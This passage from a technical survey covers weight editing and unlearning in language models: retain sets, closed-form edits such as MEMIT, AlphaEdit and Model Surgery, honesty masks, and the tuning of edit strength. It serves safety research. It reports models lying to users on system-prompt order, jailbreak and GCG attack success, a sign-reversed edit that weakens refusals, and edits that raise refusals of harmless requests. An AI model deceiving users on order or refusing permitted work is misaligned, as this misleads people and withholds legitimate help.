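| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5 → 3.9 | 49.3 → 48.0 | 73.9 → 72.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6 → 23.3 | 41.1 → 40.6 | 57.1 → 56.3 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8 → 99.6 | 42.7 → 42.1 | 58.0 → 58.2 |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0 → 66.9 | 38.4 → 28.1 | 52.4 → 32.3 |

The edit's main effect on Qwen was to make it refuse, and the model could still pick the right answers to WMDP questions. SmolLM almost never refused before or after the edit. Only Granite lost much hazardous knowledge, and its MMLU score also fell by 20 points.

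Ronchetti's experiment can't show that the projection saved any harmless knowledge. Ronchetti presents the four models' compliance with almost every harmless question after the edit as evidence that the projection works. But the models complied with nearly all of these questions before the edit too, and Qwen's compliance didn't fall when Ronchetti trained it without the projection. The score also measures only whether a model complied, so a wrong answer counts as much as a right one. The experiment includes no comparison with RMU or NPO.

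### Choosing the retain set

Most of these methods depend on the retain set, and the examples most in need of protection are the ones most like the forget set. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, prove this for simple models. They define damage by comparison with a model retrained without the forgotten data, so a change that retraining would also have caused doesn't count. In their first case, a linear model predicts a number from a feature vector *x*, and gradient ascent removes one example $x_f$. The gradient for that example always points along $x_f$, so the weights move only in that direction. The prediction for another example $x_q$ then shifts in proportion to the overlap $\langle x_q, x_f\rangle$, and on average its squared error exceeds the retrained model's by

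$$\langle x_q, x_f\rangle^2 \cdot c\,\sigma^2$$

plus a remainder that shrinks as the data set grows. Here σ² is the noise in the data, and *c* doesn't depend on $x_q$. For vectors of length 1, a neighbour with a cosine similarity of 0.9 suffers nine times the damage of one with a similarity of 0.3.

Dolgova and Stich's second result concerns a classifier trained together on random labels for the forget set and correct labels for the entire retain set. In the limit of long training and vanishing weight decay, its predictions on the retained examples match those of the retrained model, on average. Its predictions on new examples may not match, because any part of a new example's feature vector that comes from the forgotten examples keeps its error. They conclude that the editor also needs better targets for the forget set, and propose taking them from a small model trained only on the forget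 set's retained neighbours. Their proofs cover linear and logistic models, and their experiments use image classifiers. When they deleted the digit 9 from a handwritten-digit classifier, accuracy dropped most for the digits that the network represents as similar to 9.

Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. They measured how far each retain example lay from the forget set in the model's activations and how much its answer changed after unlearning. The closest examples lost the most. Their remedy, adaptive neighbourhood sampling, ranks the retain examples by distance and draws the near ones more often during training. An example's weight is

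$$w = 1 + \beta\cdot\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{rank}}{\lceil\alpha N\rceil}\right)$$

where *N* is the size of the retain set, α is the fraction that gets extra weight and β sets how much. With 1,000 examples, α = 0.2 and β = 3, the nearest example has a weight of almost 4, the hundredth 2.5, and everything from the two-hundredth on 1. The nearest fifth then supplies 38% of the draws. Despite the name, Xu and colleagues compute the ranking once, before training. They checked it on part of RWKU and found that it hardly changed during the edit.

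They added this sampling to a reinforcement-learning method that penalises the words stating the forgotten fact. The score on neighbouring facts rose from 61.6 to 67.7 with one training algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 with another, while the score on forgotten facts changed by at most half a point. These gains are larger than those from adding either standard preservation term to NPO, but the set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison. The unedited model scored 87.6 on neighbouring facts, so most of the damage remained.

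When the target is hazardous knowledge, the related knowledge to protect is legitimate work in the same field. The Wikipedia articles that Li and colleagues used for RMU didn't represent that work well. Sondej and colleagues instead gave their baselines 1,000 web documents as retain data, on biology or computer science depending on the target. Someone has to screen the retain documents, because any that contain the hazardous material would make the preservation term work against the removal term.

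When the target is a disposition, its neighbours need to be examples that differ from the harmful ones only in the behaviour. For sycophancy, Sondej and colleagues paired each flattering answer with an impartial answer to the same prompt. For animal abuse, they had a language model rewrite each harmful exchange into a harmless one with nearly the same wording, for instance by changing "torture" to "nurture". The harmless exchanges already in the original data set worked about as well, so very close matching may not be worth the effort.

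When the examples in a pair share a prompt, a KL term on that prompt protects the sycophancy that the editor wants to remove, because the frozen copy is sycophantic there. Cross-entropy on the impartial answers avoids this, and KL can be used on other prompts, where the frozen copy already behaves well. Dolgova and Stich's second result is also a reason to keep some neighbours out of the retain set and use them only for testing, because an edit may harm them even if the neighbours in the training data look fine.

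### Behaviour that the retain data don't represent

A language model has billions of weights, and many settings of them give nearly the same predictions on a few thousand retain examples. The removal term can move the model to any of those settings without raising the retain loss. A larger λ doesn't help, because it multiplies a penalty that is already close to zero. Fisher values, the signs in MUDMAN's mask and Ronchetti's protected directions also come from samples of text, so they have the same limitation. RepSelect's main version replaces the sample with an assumption about which directions matter, and the protection fails wherever that assumption is wrong.

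In Granite, for example, the projection protected the directions that harmless ConceptGuard questions use. The edited model still answered more than 99% of those questions, but it lost 20 points on MMLU. More varied retain data would narrow the gap, but an editor can only add examples of abilities that somebody has thought to list. Finding unforeseen damage requires separate tests on material not used in the edit.

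## Edits computed by formula instead of training

Training lowers a loss in many small steps because the minimum usually can't be calculated directly. If the loss is a sum of squared errors and each error depends linearly on the weights, an editor can set the derivative to zero and solve for the new weights, which is called a closed-form edit. Researchers first used such edits to replace facts, then applied similar linear algebra to toxic language and to lying on request. Some later methods compute the weight change directly from measured activations, without minimising a loss.

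### ROME and MEMIT

ROME and its successor MEMIT, both by Meng and colleagues, treat the last matrix of an MLP as a lookup table. The matrix's input vector *k* is the key, and its output *v* = *Wk*, which is added to the residual stream, is the value. To make the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, these methods keep the key for "Space Needle" and change its value.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Scale Knowledge Washing*, set the problem out as follows. Let the columns of *K* be the old keys and those of *V* their values, and assume that the original weights *W*₀ are already the best least-squares fit, so that $W_0KK^{\top} = VK^{\top}$. Given new keys $K_e$ and new values $V_e$, the editor looks for the change Δ that minimises

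$$\|(W_0+\Delta)K - V\|^2 + \|(W_0+\Delta)K_e - V_e\|^2$$

The first term preserves the old associations and the second overwrites the unwanted ones. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$(W_0+\Delta)(KK^{\top} + K_eK_e^{\top}) = VK^{\top} + V_eK_e^{\top}$$

Subtracting $W_0KK^{\top} = VK^{\top}$ from both sides leaves Δ on its own:

$$\Delta = R\,K_e^{\top}\,(KK^{\top} + K_eK_e^{\top})^{-1}, \qquad R = V_e - W_0K_e$$

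Each column of the residual *R* is the gap, for one fact, between the value the editor wants and the value the matrix gives now. $K_e^{\top}$ ties each column to the key that should trigger it. $KK^{\top}$ measures how heavily the old keys use each input direction, and because the formula inverts it, the edit changes the matrix less along the directions those keys use most. $K_eK_e^{\top}$ does the same for the new keys and stops the edit from overshooting. *K* is unavailable because nobody can list everything a matrix has stored, but the activations from 100,000 passages of Wikipedia text give a usable estimate of $KK^{\top}$.

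For a single new key, let $s = k^{\top}(KK^{\top})^{-1}k$. The formula closes a fraction $s/(1 + s)$ of the gap between the key's current value and its new one, so a key that lies along directions the existing keys use heavily gets only part of its new value. ROME edits one fact in one layer and closes the gap completely. MEMIT edits batches of up to about 10,000 facts and spreads the change over several neighbouring layers, recomputing the keys at each layer. Causal tracing was used to help choose which layers to edit, although Hase and colleagues found it a poor guide.

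These methods still use gradient descent to find a value vector that makes the model output "Paris". A forward pass supplies the keys, and the formula computes only the weight change.

Deletion fits this scheme less well. An editor can replace the answer with the end-of-text marker, but Wang, Wu and colleagues object that this adds new associations instead of removing old ones. Removing the old ones would require refitting the matrix to the remaining keys and values, which nobody has. They therefore search numerically for the Δ that most disturbs the outputs for unwanted keys while limiting the disturbance to general text. They start from MEMIT's solution because random starting points often gave poor results. Their problem has an exact solution, but every row of that Δ points in the same direction, so a fact whose key has no component in that direction would survive.

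### AlphaEdit's null-space projection

MEMIT balances preserving old associations against storing new ones. AlphaEdit, a method from 2024, instead confines the change to directions that preserved keys hardly use, as Ronchetti's projection does. It finds these directions by computing the eigenvectors of $KK^{\top}$ and keeping those with eigenvalues close to zero. The projection *P* onto these directions satisfies *PK* ≈ 0, and AlphaEdit solves for the best change of the form Δ*P*.

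For example, a matrix with two inputs and one output might have weights $W_0$ = (2, 1). The preserved key $k_0$ = (0.6, 0.8) and the new key $k_e$ = (1, 0) both produce an output of 2, and the edit should raise the output for $k_e$ to 5. Adding (3, 0) to the weights does this, but it also raises the output for $k_0$ to 3.8.

The only direction at right angles to $k_0$ is *n* = (0.8, −0.6), so

$$P = nn^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & -0.48 \\ -0.48 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix}$$

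Projecting the first attempt gives (3, 0)*P* = (1.92, −1.44). This protects $k_0$ but raises the new output only to 3.92, which is why AlphaEdit builds *P* into the problem before solving it. Every permitted change is a multiple of *n*. Since $k_e$ · *n* = 0.8, the multiple has to be 3/0.8 = 3.75, and the change is (3, −2.25). The new weights are (5, −1.25). They give 5 for the new key and 5 × 0.6 − 1.25 × 0.8 = 2 for the old one. (AlphaEdit also penalises the size of the change, which this example leaves out.)

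MEMIT's formula gives the same answer here, because two weights can satisfy two constraints exactly. The methods differ when the preserved keys use every direction at least a little. MEMIT then compromises between keeping the old outputs and producing the new ones, while AlphaEdit changes the weights along the least-used directions as if the preserved keys didn't use them, which causes some small damage to the old outputs.

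The projection requires a larger change when the new key is more similar to a preserved one. In the example, the change has a length of 3.75. If the two keys had a cosine similarity of 0.99, the change would need a length of about 21, and if they were parallel, no permitted change would work. Harmful and harmless questions about the same subject may well have keys that similar.

### ProFS

A disposition such as toxic language has no list of keys and values to rewrite, so ProFS works on a matrix's outputs instead. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, describe the procedure. The editor runs matched toxic and non-toxic texts through the model, computes a residual-stream vector for each sentence, and takes the centred differences between the two groups. A singular value decomposition finds the directions that account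 for most of these differences. The leading ones become the columns of *V*, and the edit to selected MLP output matrices is

$$W \leftarrow (I - VV^{\top})\,W$$

AlphaEdit's projection multiplies the weight change on the right and filters its inputs, while the ProFS projection multiplies the weights themselves on the left and filters their outputs. Suppose *V* is the single direction (0.6, 0.8) and a matrix outputs (5, 5) to the residual stream. The component along *V* is 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7. ProFS subtracts 7 × (0.6, 0.8), which leaves (0.8, −0.6). An output already at right angles to *V* does not change.

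ProFS has the same aim as Atil and colleagues' probe loss, which trained the weights until activations had no component along a toxic direction. ProFS edits the weights in one step, but it has no preservation term and removes the direction for every text, including a novel or a medical answer that needs it. Attention heads and unedited MLPs can still write along *V*. Atil and colleagues also found that the toxic direction varies with depth, so a basis computed at one layer may fit another badly.

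### Model Surgery

Model Surgery changes when neurons respond instead of what they write. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Model Surgery*, average a text's activations over its tokens and train a linear probe to recognise the unwanted behaviour. On unseen examples, their probes were right 90% of the time for toxicity and 96% for jailbroken answers. They then look through the rows of all the MLP gate matrices, which help determine how strongly each neuron responds. They pick the rows that point most nearly opposite to the probe direction *w*, and add a multiple of *w* to each:

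$$g \leftarrow g + \alpha w$$

The edit raises the gate's input by α(*w* · *x*) for an activation *x*. Because *w* · *x* is large on toxic text, neurons that normally stay off there switch on, and their output should move the stream away from toxicity. Little changes on mathematics questions, where the activations are almost at right angles to *w*.

In Llama-2-7B, the edit changed 16,384 of 352,256 gate rows. Toxicity fell from 51.4% to 5.2% on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to draw abusive continuations, and from 79.1% to 39.9% on a second test, ToxiGen. The average score on four ability tests fell from 35.9 to 34.9. DPO, the preference-training method, reduced toxicity to 8.5% on the first test but only to 68.7% on the second, with a slightly better ability score of 35.6. The results table lists half an hour on one GPU for the edit and 6.9 hours for DPO, although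 the speed-up over fine-tuning stated in the text is only 4.8-fold.

Adding random noise instead of the probe left toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts at 41.2%. Adding the probe to random rows cut it to 15.0% but left toxicity on ToxiGen at 74.5%. The direction mattered more than the choice of rows on RealToxicityPrompts, while both mattered on ToxiGen. Reversing the sign of α makes a model less safe. A positive edit raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals of jailbreak prompts from 64.6% to 77.4%, and a negative edit lowered them to 49.5%.

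### Masks from 25 pairs of prompts

The most extensively tested formula edit of this kind targets obedience to harmful orders. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, start with 25 general-knowledge questions. They pair each request for a false answer with a request for a truthful one, and record the activations in both conditions. Input channel *j* of a matrix is the entry of its input that multiplies column *j* of the weights. For each prompt they compute the channel's length over all tokens (the square root of the summed squares), and average this over the false-answer prompts ($n_j^F$) and the truthful ones ($n_j^T$). The contrast and the score for each weight are

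$$c_j = \frac{r\,n_j^F - n_j^T}{1+r}, \qquad s_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,c_j$$

With their default *r* = 0.37, the contrast is positive only if the channel is more than 2.7 times as active under orders to give a false answer. Averages of 6 and 2 pass, and averages of 5 and 2 fail. The mask *M* then selects the highest-scoring 4% of weights in each attention and MLP matrix, and the edit is

$$W' = W \odot (1 + \alpha M)$$

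Setting α to −1 makes the selected weights zero, and setting it to −1.25 reverses their sign and shrinks them to a quarter of their size. Editing only the 0.1% to 0.8% of weights in channels with a positive contrast worked just as well as editing all 4%.

To test honesty, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues used system prompts from Liars' Bench that order the model to deceive the user about a fact. An answer counts as honest if it matches what the unedited model says without such a prompt. They built a second mask from 25 questions about gender to counter orders to answer in a sexist way. The steering baseline is Contrastive Activation Addition at one layer. All figures are percentages.

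| Model | Honest: unedited | Honesty prompt | Steering | Edit | Sexist: unedited | Fairness prompt | Edit | Edit and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.0 | 66.7 | 83.3 | 87.7 | 84.5 | 37.9 | 32.8 | 5.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 68.4 | 81.7 | 78.1 | 90.8 | 15.5 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 0.0 |
| Falcon3-3B | 80.9 | 81.9 | 84.2 | 90.8 | 50.0 | 23.3 | 21.6 | 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81.7 | 92.7 | 91.1 | 94.4 | 67.2 | 23.3 | 15.5 | 5.2 |

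On the fifth model, OLMo-2-7B, the main results show the edit beating the honesty prompt by 72.5% to 69.1%, but an appendix shows it losing by 60.3% to 77.5% on the same benchmark. The printed five-model averages are also consistent with the results for the smaller OLMo-2-1B, not the 7B row. The claim that the edit wins on all five models is therefore unreliable. The edit's lead over the fairness prompt was larger than statistical noise only on OLMo-2-1B, where sexist answers fell from 72.4% to 62.1% with the prompt and to 48.3% with the edit. Human raters saw a smaller effect, finding sexist content in 53% of unedited replies, 48% with the prompt and 38% after the edit, and these differences weren't significant.

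The choice of weights matters in this method. Across five models, deleting random weights of similar size changed the lying rate by 0.3 points on average, whereas deleting a chosen mask lowered it by up to 22.2 points. This agrees with Eswar and colleagues' result that zeroing weights works only if the right ones are chosen. The most effective masks came from prompts that asked for a false answer as fiction, not from explicit orders to lie, so the edit seems to weaken compliance with requests for falsehoods rather than an intention to deceive. It didn't change lying under pressure when the model had no order to lie. Deleting the Llama sexism mask, which was built without prompts about lying, also raised honest answers from 37.9% to 74.7%. This suggests that the edit partly removes a general readiness to follow unwelcome orders.

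**Other formats and languages.** In a separate test with 200 prompt pairs, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues built masks from one prompt format and tried them on others, such as multiple choice and instructions to lie hidden in a retrieved document. Across four models, the edited versions gave honest answers in new single-turn formats 95.8% of the time on average, compared with 83.4% for steering and 65.3% with no edit. The masks worked less consistently in conversations that already contained a false answer, where Llama's honesty rate rose from 21.4% to 90.3% but Falcon's fell from 58.4% to 51.3% and Phi's from 68.0% to 66.2%. When the instruction to lie was in Spanish or Chinese, the original masks kept Phi at 93–94%. On Qwen2.5-3B, an English honesty prompt did about 3 points better than the edit, and on OLMo-2-1B, prompting or steering did up to 9 points better.

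The honesty masks made models less likely to comply with legitimate requests for false statements, such as a story in which a character says something false. The edited models seldom refused these requests, but they usually corrected the false claim. Llama's compliance with role-play requests fell from 98% to 54%. The masks also reduced scores on MMLU and on IFEval, a test of format instructions. The last column shows how often models with the sexism mask followed harmless style instructions, such as talking like a pirate. Each cell gives the percentages before and after the edit.

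| Model | Legitimate false statements | IFEval | MMLU | Harmless style orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7 → 68.0 | 69.5 → 59.7 | 65.8 → 57.4 | 95.8 → 79.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 88.0 → 78.0 | 65.4 → 53.4 | 64.8 → 61.8 | 87.5 → 91.7 |
| Falcon3-3B | 82.7 → 70.7 | 61.6 → 55.5 | 52.3 → 49.7 | 83.3 → 79.2 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 70.7 → 74.7 | 61.2 → 62.5 | 36.0 → 33.8 | 66.7 → 70.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 80.7 → 72.7 | 58.8 → 54.3 | 63.1 → 62.4 | 87.5 → 66.7 |

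The style test had only 24 items, so one answer moves a score by 4 points. The other losses are harder to dismiss. The checks used to choose the edits covered only perplexity and honesty, so they missed these losses. When the researchers limited MMLU loss to 5 points and chose every method's settings again, the edit kept its average lead.

The method also takes more work than collecting 25 pairs. Building one mask takes under two minutes on an 8-billion-weight model, but choosing among 30 settings required about 22,000 test answers per model. Much of the advantage comes from that search. When every model used the same family of prompts, the best family led the strongest alternative by 1.8 points on Liars' Bench, which is within statistical noise, and trailed it by 0.3 points on a second lying benchmark.

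### The April 2026 comparison

Si and colleagues tested seven training-free methods and a standard safety prompt on four models under the same conditions. They left out weight edits, including ProFS, on the grounds that these mainly target toxic content, so their results provide a baseline for formula edits but don't rank them. These are some of their results for Mistral-7B. Chat quality is a language model's rating of answers to the MT-Bench questions, and the attack is GCG, which appends an optimised string to a harmful request.

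| Method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Attack success | MMLU | Chat quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 9% | 78.0% | 55.6% | 8.2 |
| Safety prompt | 90.0% | 23% | 10.0% | 52.1% | 7.8 |
| Goal prioritisation prompt | 99.0% | 38% | 1.0% | 32.8% | 8.9 |
| Steering towards refusal | 75.0% | 19% | 39.0% | 55.6% | 5.6 |
| Steering against sycophancy | 79.0% | 18% | 33.0% | 55.6% | 1.7 |
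| ROSE (contrastive decoding) | 82.5% | 12% | 18.0% | 52.4% | 7.2 |

A few sentences of instruction improved safety more than either steering vector did, but also led to more refusals of harmless requests. Steering against sycophancy left the model nearly unusable for chat. Its MMLU score is not good evidence to the contrary, because both steering vectors left MMLU unchanged to three digits on three of the four models, which suggests that they barely affected the outputs used to score the test.

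Some of these methods also slow the model down every time it runs, which a weight edit does not. On Llama-2-7B, an average answer took 8.6 seconds with no intervention, 10.8 seconds with steering towards refusal, and 19.3 seconds with ROSE, which needs an extra pass for each token.

### When a formula is the better choice

A formula works well when the editor can state the target as a linear condition on one matrix, such as a new value for a known key or a direction that its output should not contain. It needs little data and no optimiser state, so an editor with one GPU can try several versions in a day. The same activations and settings always give the same weights, but the result still depends on which prompts are used. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that masks from two separate sets of 25 prompts shared only 49–58% of the weights that mattered, and that Llama's share of honest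 answers ranged from 84% to 90% across three random sets.

The linear assumption first breaks down between layers. Each formula treats the inputs *X* to a matrix as fixed, but an edit to an earlier layer changes them by some Δ*X*. With one row of *X* per token, the matrix's output then changes by

$$X(W'-W)^{\top} + \Delta X\,W'^{\top}$$

The formula controls only the first part. The second part passes through attention and nonlinear functions, and grows with the size and number of edits. MEMIT limits the problem by recomputing keys at each layer, but damage can still build up over many successive edits.

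A behaviour may also share its directions with a capability that should be preserved. Si and colleagues applied a linear projection intended to improve truthfulness, with settings chosen in advance, to the activations of Llama-3.1-70B. Chat quality fell from 8.95 to 1.00 and refusals of harmful requests fell from 88% to zero, while MMLU dropped only from 63.8% to 61.7%. Training with a preservation term would at least have measured the change in the model's predictions, whereas an edit computed by formula uses no feedback from the final output.

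For sycophancy, training is the better choice, because the right answer differs from prompt to prompt and removing a direction doesn't supply one.

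## Setting the strength of an edit

A multiplier, such as the α in Model Surgery, usually sets the strength of a formula edit. The strength of a trained edit depends on the weights of the loss terms, the learning rate, the number of steps and the size of the mask. Increasing any of these settings tends to remove more of the behaviour but also do more damage to the model, and the damage usually grows faster than the removal.

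### An illustration with two weights

An idealised model shows why. It is only an illustration, because it treats removal as proportional to the weight change and damage as quadratic in it, which is roughly right only for small edits. Let Δ be the weight change and *g* the removal gradient, here pointing in the direction that weakens the behaviour fastest. Then

$$\text{removal} = g\cdot\Delta, \qquad \text{damage} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top}H\,\Delta$$

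*H* is the curvature of the retain loss, a matrix of second derivatives that measures how sharply the loss rises in each direction. The damage has no linear term because the model starts at the minimum of the retain loss. This always holds for a KL term, for which *H* is the Fisher information matrix that Fisher penalties are based on.

To find the least damaging edit with a removal of *r*, we minimise ½ΔᵀHΔ − μ(*g*·Δ − *r*), where the multiplier μ enforces the target. Setting the derivative to zero gives Δ = μH⁻¹*g*, and the target then requires μ = *r*/κ. The result is

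$$\Delta = \frac{r}{\kappa}\,H^{-1}g, \qquad \text{damage} = \frac{r^2}{2\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = g^{\top}H^{-1}g$$

Twice the removal costs four times the damage. A large κ means that the behaviour is cheap to remove.

Suppose two weights have *H* = diag(1, 100) and *g* = (1, 1). Both weights affect the behaviour equally, but moving the second does a hundred times as much damage. Here κ is 1 + 1/100 = 1.01. A removal of 1 does the following damage.

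| Edit | Weight change | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Best edit, both weights free | (0.990, 0.0099) | 0.495 |
| First weight only | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| Second weight only | (0, 1) | 50 |
| Plain gradient step, both weights free | (0.5, 0.5) | 12.6 |

Any edit that a mask allows is also possible without the mask, because an unmasked edit can also leave weights unchanged. A mask therefore can't improve the measured trade-off in this model, and a badly chosen one makes it a hundred times worse. If masking helps a fully optimised edit, it must do so by preventing damage that the retain set does not measure. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' experiment, in which training the right value vectors gave no better balance of forgetting and retention than training the wrong ones.

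In the last row, however, a plain gradient step, which ignores curvature, does about 25 times as much damage as the best edit. Freezing the second weight would cut that damage from 12.6 to 0.5, so a mask can also compensate for an optimiser that stops well short of the best edit.

*CrispEdit* (2026) uses a similar calculation in a working method. It lowers the editing loss while limiting a quadratic estimate of capability loss, and enforces that limit by removing the highest-curvature directions from each update. In the example, this would freeze the second weight, and the capability loss would be 0.5 instead of 0.495. An editor can compute the curvature once and reuse it for many edits.

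### Sweeping the loss weights

In the same model, a preservation weight of λ leads to a removal of κ/λ. Since κ depends on the model and the target, a λ that works in one case can be far too weak or too strong in another. Bu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning as multi-task optimization*, give a striking example. They trained five models to forget 10% of the TOFU data by minimising

$$c\,L_R - (1-c)\,L_F$$

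where $L_R$ and $L_F$ are cross-entropy on the retain and forget sets, so a higher *c* gives more protection. In the table, the first number in each cell measures how much of the forgotten text the model still reproduced, and the second measures how much of the correct answer it gave to retained questions. Both run from 0 to 1 and were about 1 before the edit.

| Model | *c* = 0.9 | *c* = 0.5 | *c* = 0.1 |
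|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 0.81 / 0.99 | 0.03 / 0.31 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Falcon-1B | 0.04 / 0.43 | 0.00 / 0.31 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| GPT2-XL | 0.03 / 0.38 | 0.00 / 0.25 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.81 / 0.85 | 0.01 / 0.32 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.95 / 0.94 | 0.41 / 0.52 |

At *c* = 0.9, GPT2-XL forgot nearly everything and Mistral forgot nothing. None of the 15 runs combined good forgetting with good retention. A setting from a paper about another model is only a starting point, and the editor has to test a range of values for each new model and target.

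The editor can plot removal against retained ability for each run to get a trade-off curve, then discard any run that another run matches or beats on both axes. The remaining runs are Pareto optimal, meaning that none beats another on one axis without doing worse on the other. Bu and colleagues cite a proof that every *c* strictly between 0 and 1 leads to a Pareto-optimal model, but it assumes that training finds the global minimum, which may not exist when the removal term is gradient ascent. Pareto optimality is also a weak standard, because a model that has forgotten nothing can meet it.

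### Comparing methods at equal retained ability

A single pair of scores per method often can't settle which method is better, because one method may simply have pushed harder. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GRU*, deal with this by blending each edited model with the original:

$$\theta = \alpha\,\theta_{edited} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0$$

The fraction of the edit applied, α, is chosen so that every method keeps the same share of the model's original utility, and the methods are then compared on forgetting. In the two-weight model, blending the original and edited weights keeps a fraction α of the removal and α² of the damage, so half an edit achieves half the removal and causes a quarter of the damage. Varying α also produces a whole curve of forgetting against utility from one training run.

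Forgetting is measured on a logarithmic scale, where a model never trained on the forgotten authors scores 0. With 5% of the authors to forget, unedited Phi-1.5 scored −28.8. When both methods had to keep 90% of the model's utility, gradient ascent scored −28.1 and NPO scored −20.1. Gradient ascent had removed almost nothing at a level of damage that an editor might accept.

An unfair setting can also make a baseline method look much more destructive than it has to be. When Wang and colleagues ran RMU on Zephyr-7B, they lowered its preservation weight from the default of 1,200 to 100 because they found the official implementation unstable. The edit reduced the model's MMLU score from 58% to 41%. In Li and colleagues' earlier experiment, the first version of RMU reduced the same model's score by only 1.5 points.

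### Stopping early

Every checkpoint saved during training is another point on the curve, so an editor can set a limit on damage beforehand and use the last checkpoint that stays within it. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi did this by stopping each method at a KL divergence of 0.01. The limit has to be based on a measurement rather than a fixed number of steps, because the best stopping point varies between runs.

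Choi, Yang and Park (2026), in *SAUL*, build the stopping rule into the loss. They minimise the retain loss subject to the condition that the forget loss $L_F$ reaches a threshold *a*. A multiplier ν sets how hard the removal term pushes, and changes at each step according to

$$\nu \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \nu + \mu\,(a - L_F)\big)$$

where μ sets how fast it adjusts. Suppose *a* = 3, μ = 0.5 and ν starts at 0. If the forget loss is 1, then 2, then 4 for three steps, ν goes to 1, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0. The push continues for a while after the model passes the threshold and then switches off, leaving only the retain loss. If the forget loss later drops below the threshold, the push starts again. Choi and colleagues report that adding this controller to existing methods improved the models' utility on TOFU.

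The editor still has to choose the threshold *a*. A model that guesses uniformly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8, so setting *a* any higher would only reward confident errors. The loss of a similar model that never learned the material is a better guide, and it is usually much lower.

*Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (2025) places the hard constraint on the retain loss instead of on removal. Its multiplier rises whenever the retain loss exceeds a set limit, while the removal term stays active. In the two-weight model, a damage limit of *D* allows a removal of √(2κ*D*), so both constraints pick a point on the same curve and neither improves the trade-off. But a limit on the loss means the same thing on every model, unlike a value of λ. Requiring a set amount of removal makes sense for hazardous knowledge, where a partial edit may be worth little. For a disposition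 such as sycophancy, most developers would probably rather limit the damage and accept whatever removal that allows.

### When the gradients conflict

Let $g_u$ be the gradient of the removal loss and $g_r$ the gradient of the retain loss. If their inner product is negative, the gradients conflict, and a small gradient descent step on the removal loss raises the retain loss. Wang and colleagues found that the two gradients conflicted throughout training on the TOFU unlearning benchmark, with both gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO).

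Their method, gradient rectified unlearning (GRU), removes the harmful part of the update. Whenever the inner product is negative, it replaces the removal gradient with

$$\tilde g_u = g_u - \frac{\langle g_u, g_r\rangle}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r$$

For $g_u$ = (3, −5) and $g_r$ = (1, 1), the inner product is −2 and the corrected gradient is (4, −4), which is perpendicular to $g_r$. If the inner product is positive, the gradient is unchanged. Like MUDMAN, GRU uses a running average of retain gradients, and it also caps the length of the corrected gradient.

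MUDMAN's sign mask checks each weight separately, but GRU treats all the weights as one long vector, so harm in one layer can cancel against benefit in another. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) projects each module's gradient separately, so that a conflict in one module doesn't trigger corrections elsewhere. When some weights are frozen, they need to be masked out of both gradients before projection. In the example, if only the second weight can move, projecting first leaves a gradient of −4, which still conflicts with the retain gradient of 1.

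The next table gives Wang and colleagues' results on Phi-1.5 at equal retained utility. Each cell shows the forgetting score without GRU, then with it. Scores closer to 0 are better. The unedited model scored −28.8 on the 5% task and −40.5 on the 10% task.

| Utility kept | Gradient ascent, 5% | NPO, 5% | Gradient ascent, 10% | NPO, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | −22.0 → −8.6 | −15.7 → −9.5 | −35.3 → −20.8 | −31.9 → −15.2 |
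| 90% | −28.1 → −15.2 | −20.1 → −12.9 | −36.8 → −28.8 | −35.3 → −18.2 |
| 95% | −28.1 → −18.8 | −25.0 → −14.0 | −39.8 → −33.9 | −38.2 → −20.8 |

GRU helped in all 12 comparisons, but no score came near 0. It helped less when the task was removing hazardous knowledge. On Zephyr-7B, NPO with a retain loss lowered MMLU from 58.1% to 47.2%. Adding GRU limited the fall to 50.3%, preventing a little over a quarter of the drop, while accuracy on the WMDP biology questions stayed close to guessing.

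The cap on gradient length also controlled edit strength. Wang and colleagues varied it for gradient ascent with GRU on Llama-2-7B, which scored −32.1 for forgetting and 0.633 for utility before the edit. A cap of 0.01 gave −15.7 and 0.582. Raising it to 2 improved forgetting to −4.8 and lowered utility by only another 0.014. Raising it to 10 improved forgetting to −3.0 but lowered utility by a further 0.056. The sensible place to stop is near the point where further gains in forgetting start to bring much larger losses in utility.

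Projection protects the retain loss only to first order. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) shows that a projected step still changes the retain loss by ½η²$\tilde g_u^{\top}H\tilde g_u$ plus smaller terms. In the two-weight example, this second-order change accounts for all the damage because the model starts at the minimum of the retain loss, where $g_r$ is zero and there is nothing to project away. A single large step therefore raises the retain loss by the full 12.6. Small steps help because $g_r$ becomes nonzero as soon as the weights move, so later projections can use it.

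**Normalised gradients.** Gradients can also differ greatly in size. If the forget gradient is 50 times as long as the retain gradient, adding the two with equal weights gives an update that almost ignores the retain set. Bu and colleagues' method, NGDiff, divides each by its own length. With $g_R$ and $g_F$ for the cross-entropy gradients on the two sets, the update follows

$$g = \frac{g_R}{\|g_R\|} - \frac{g_F}{\|g_F\|}$$

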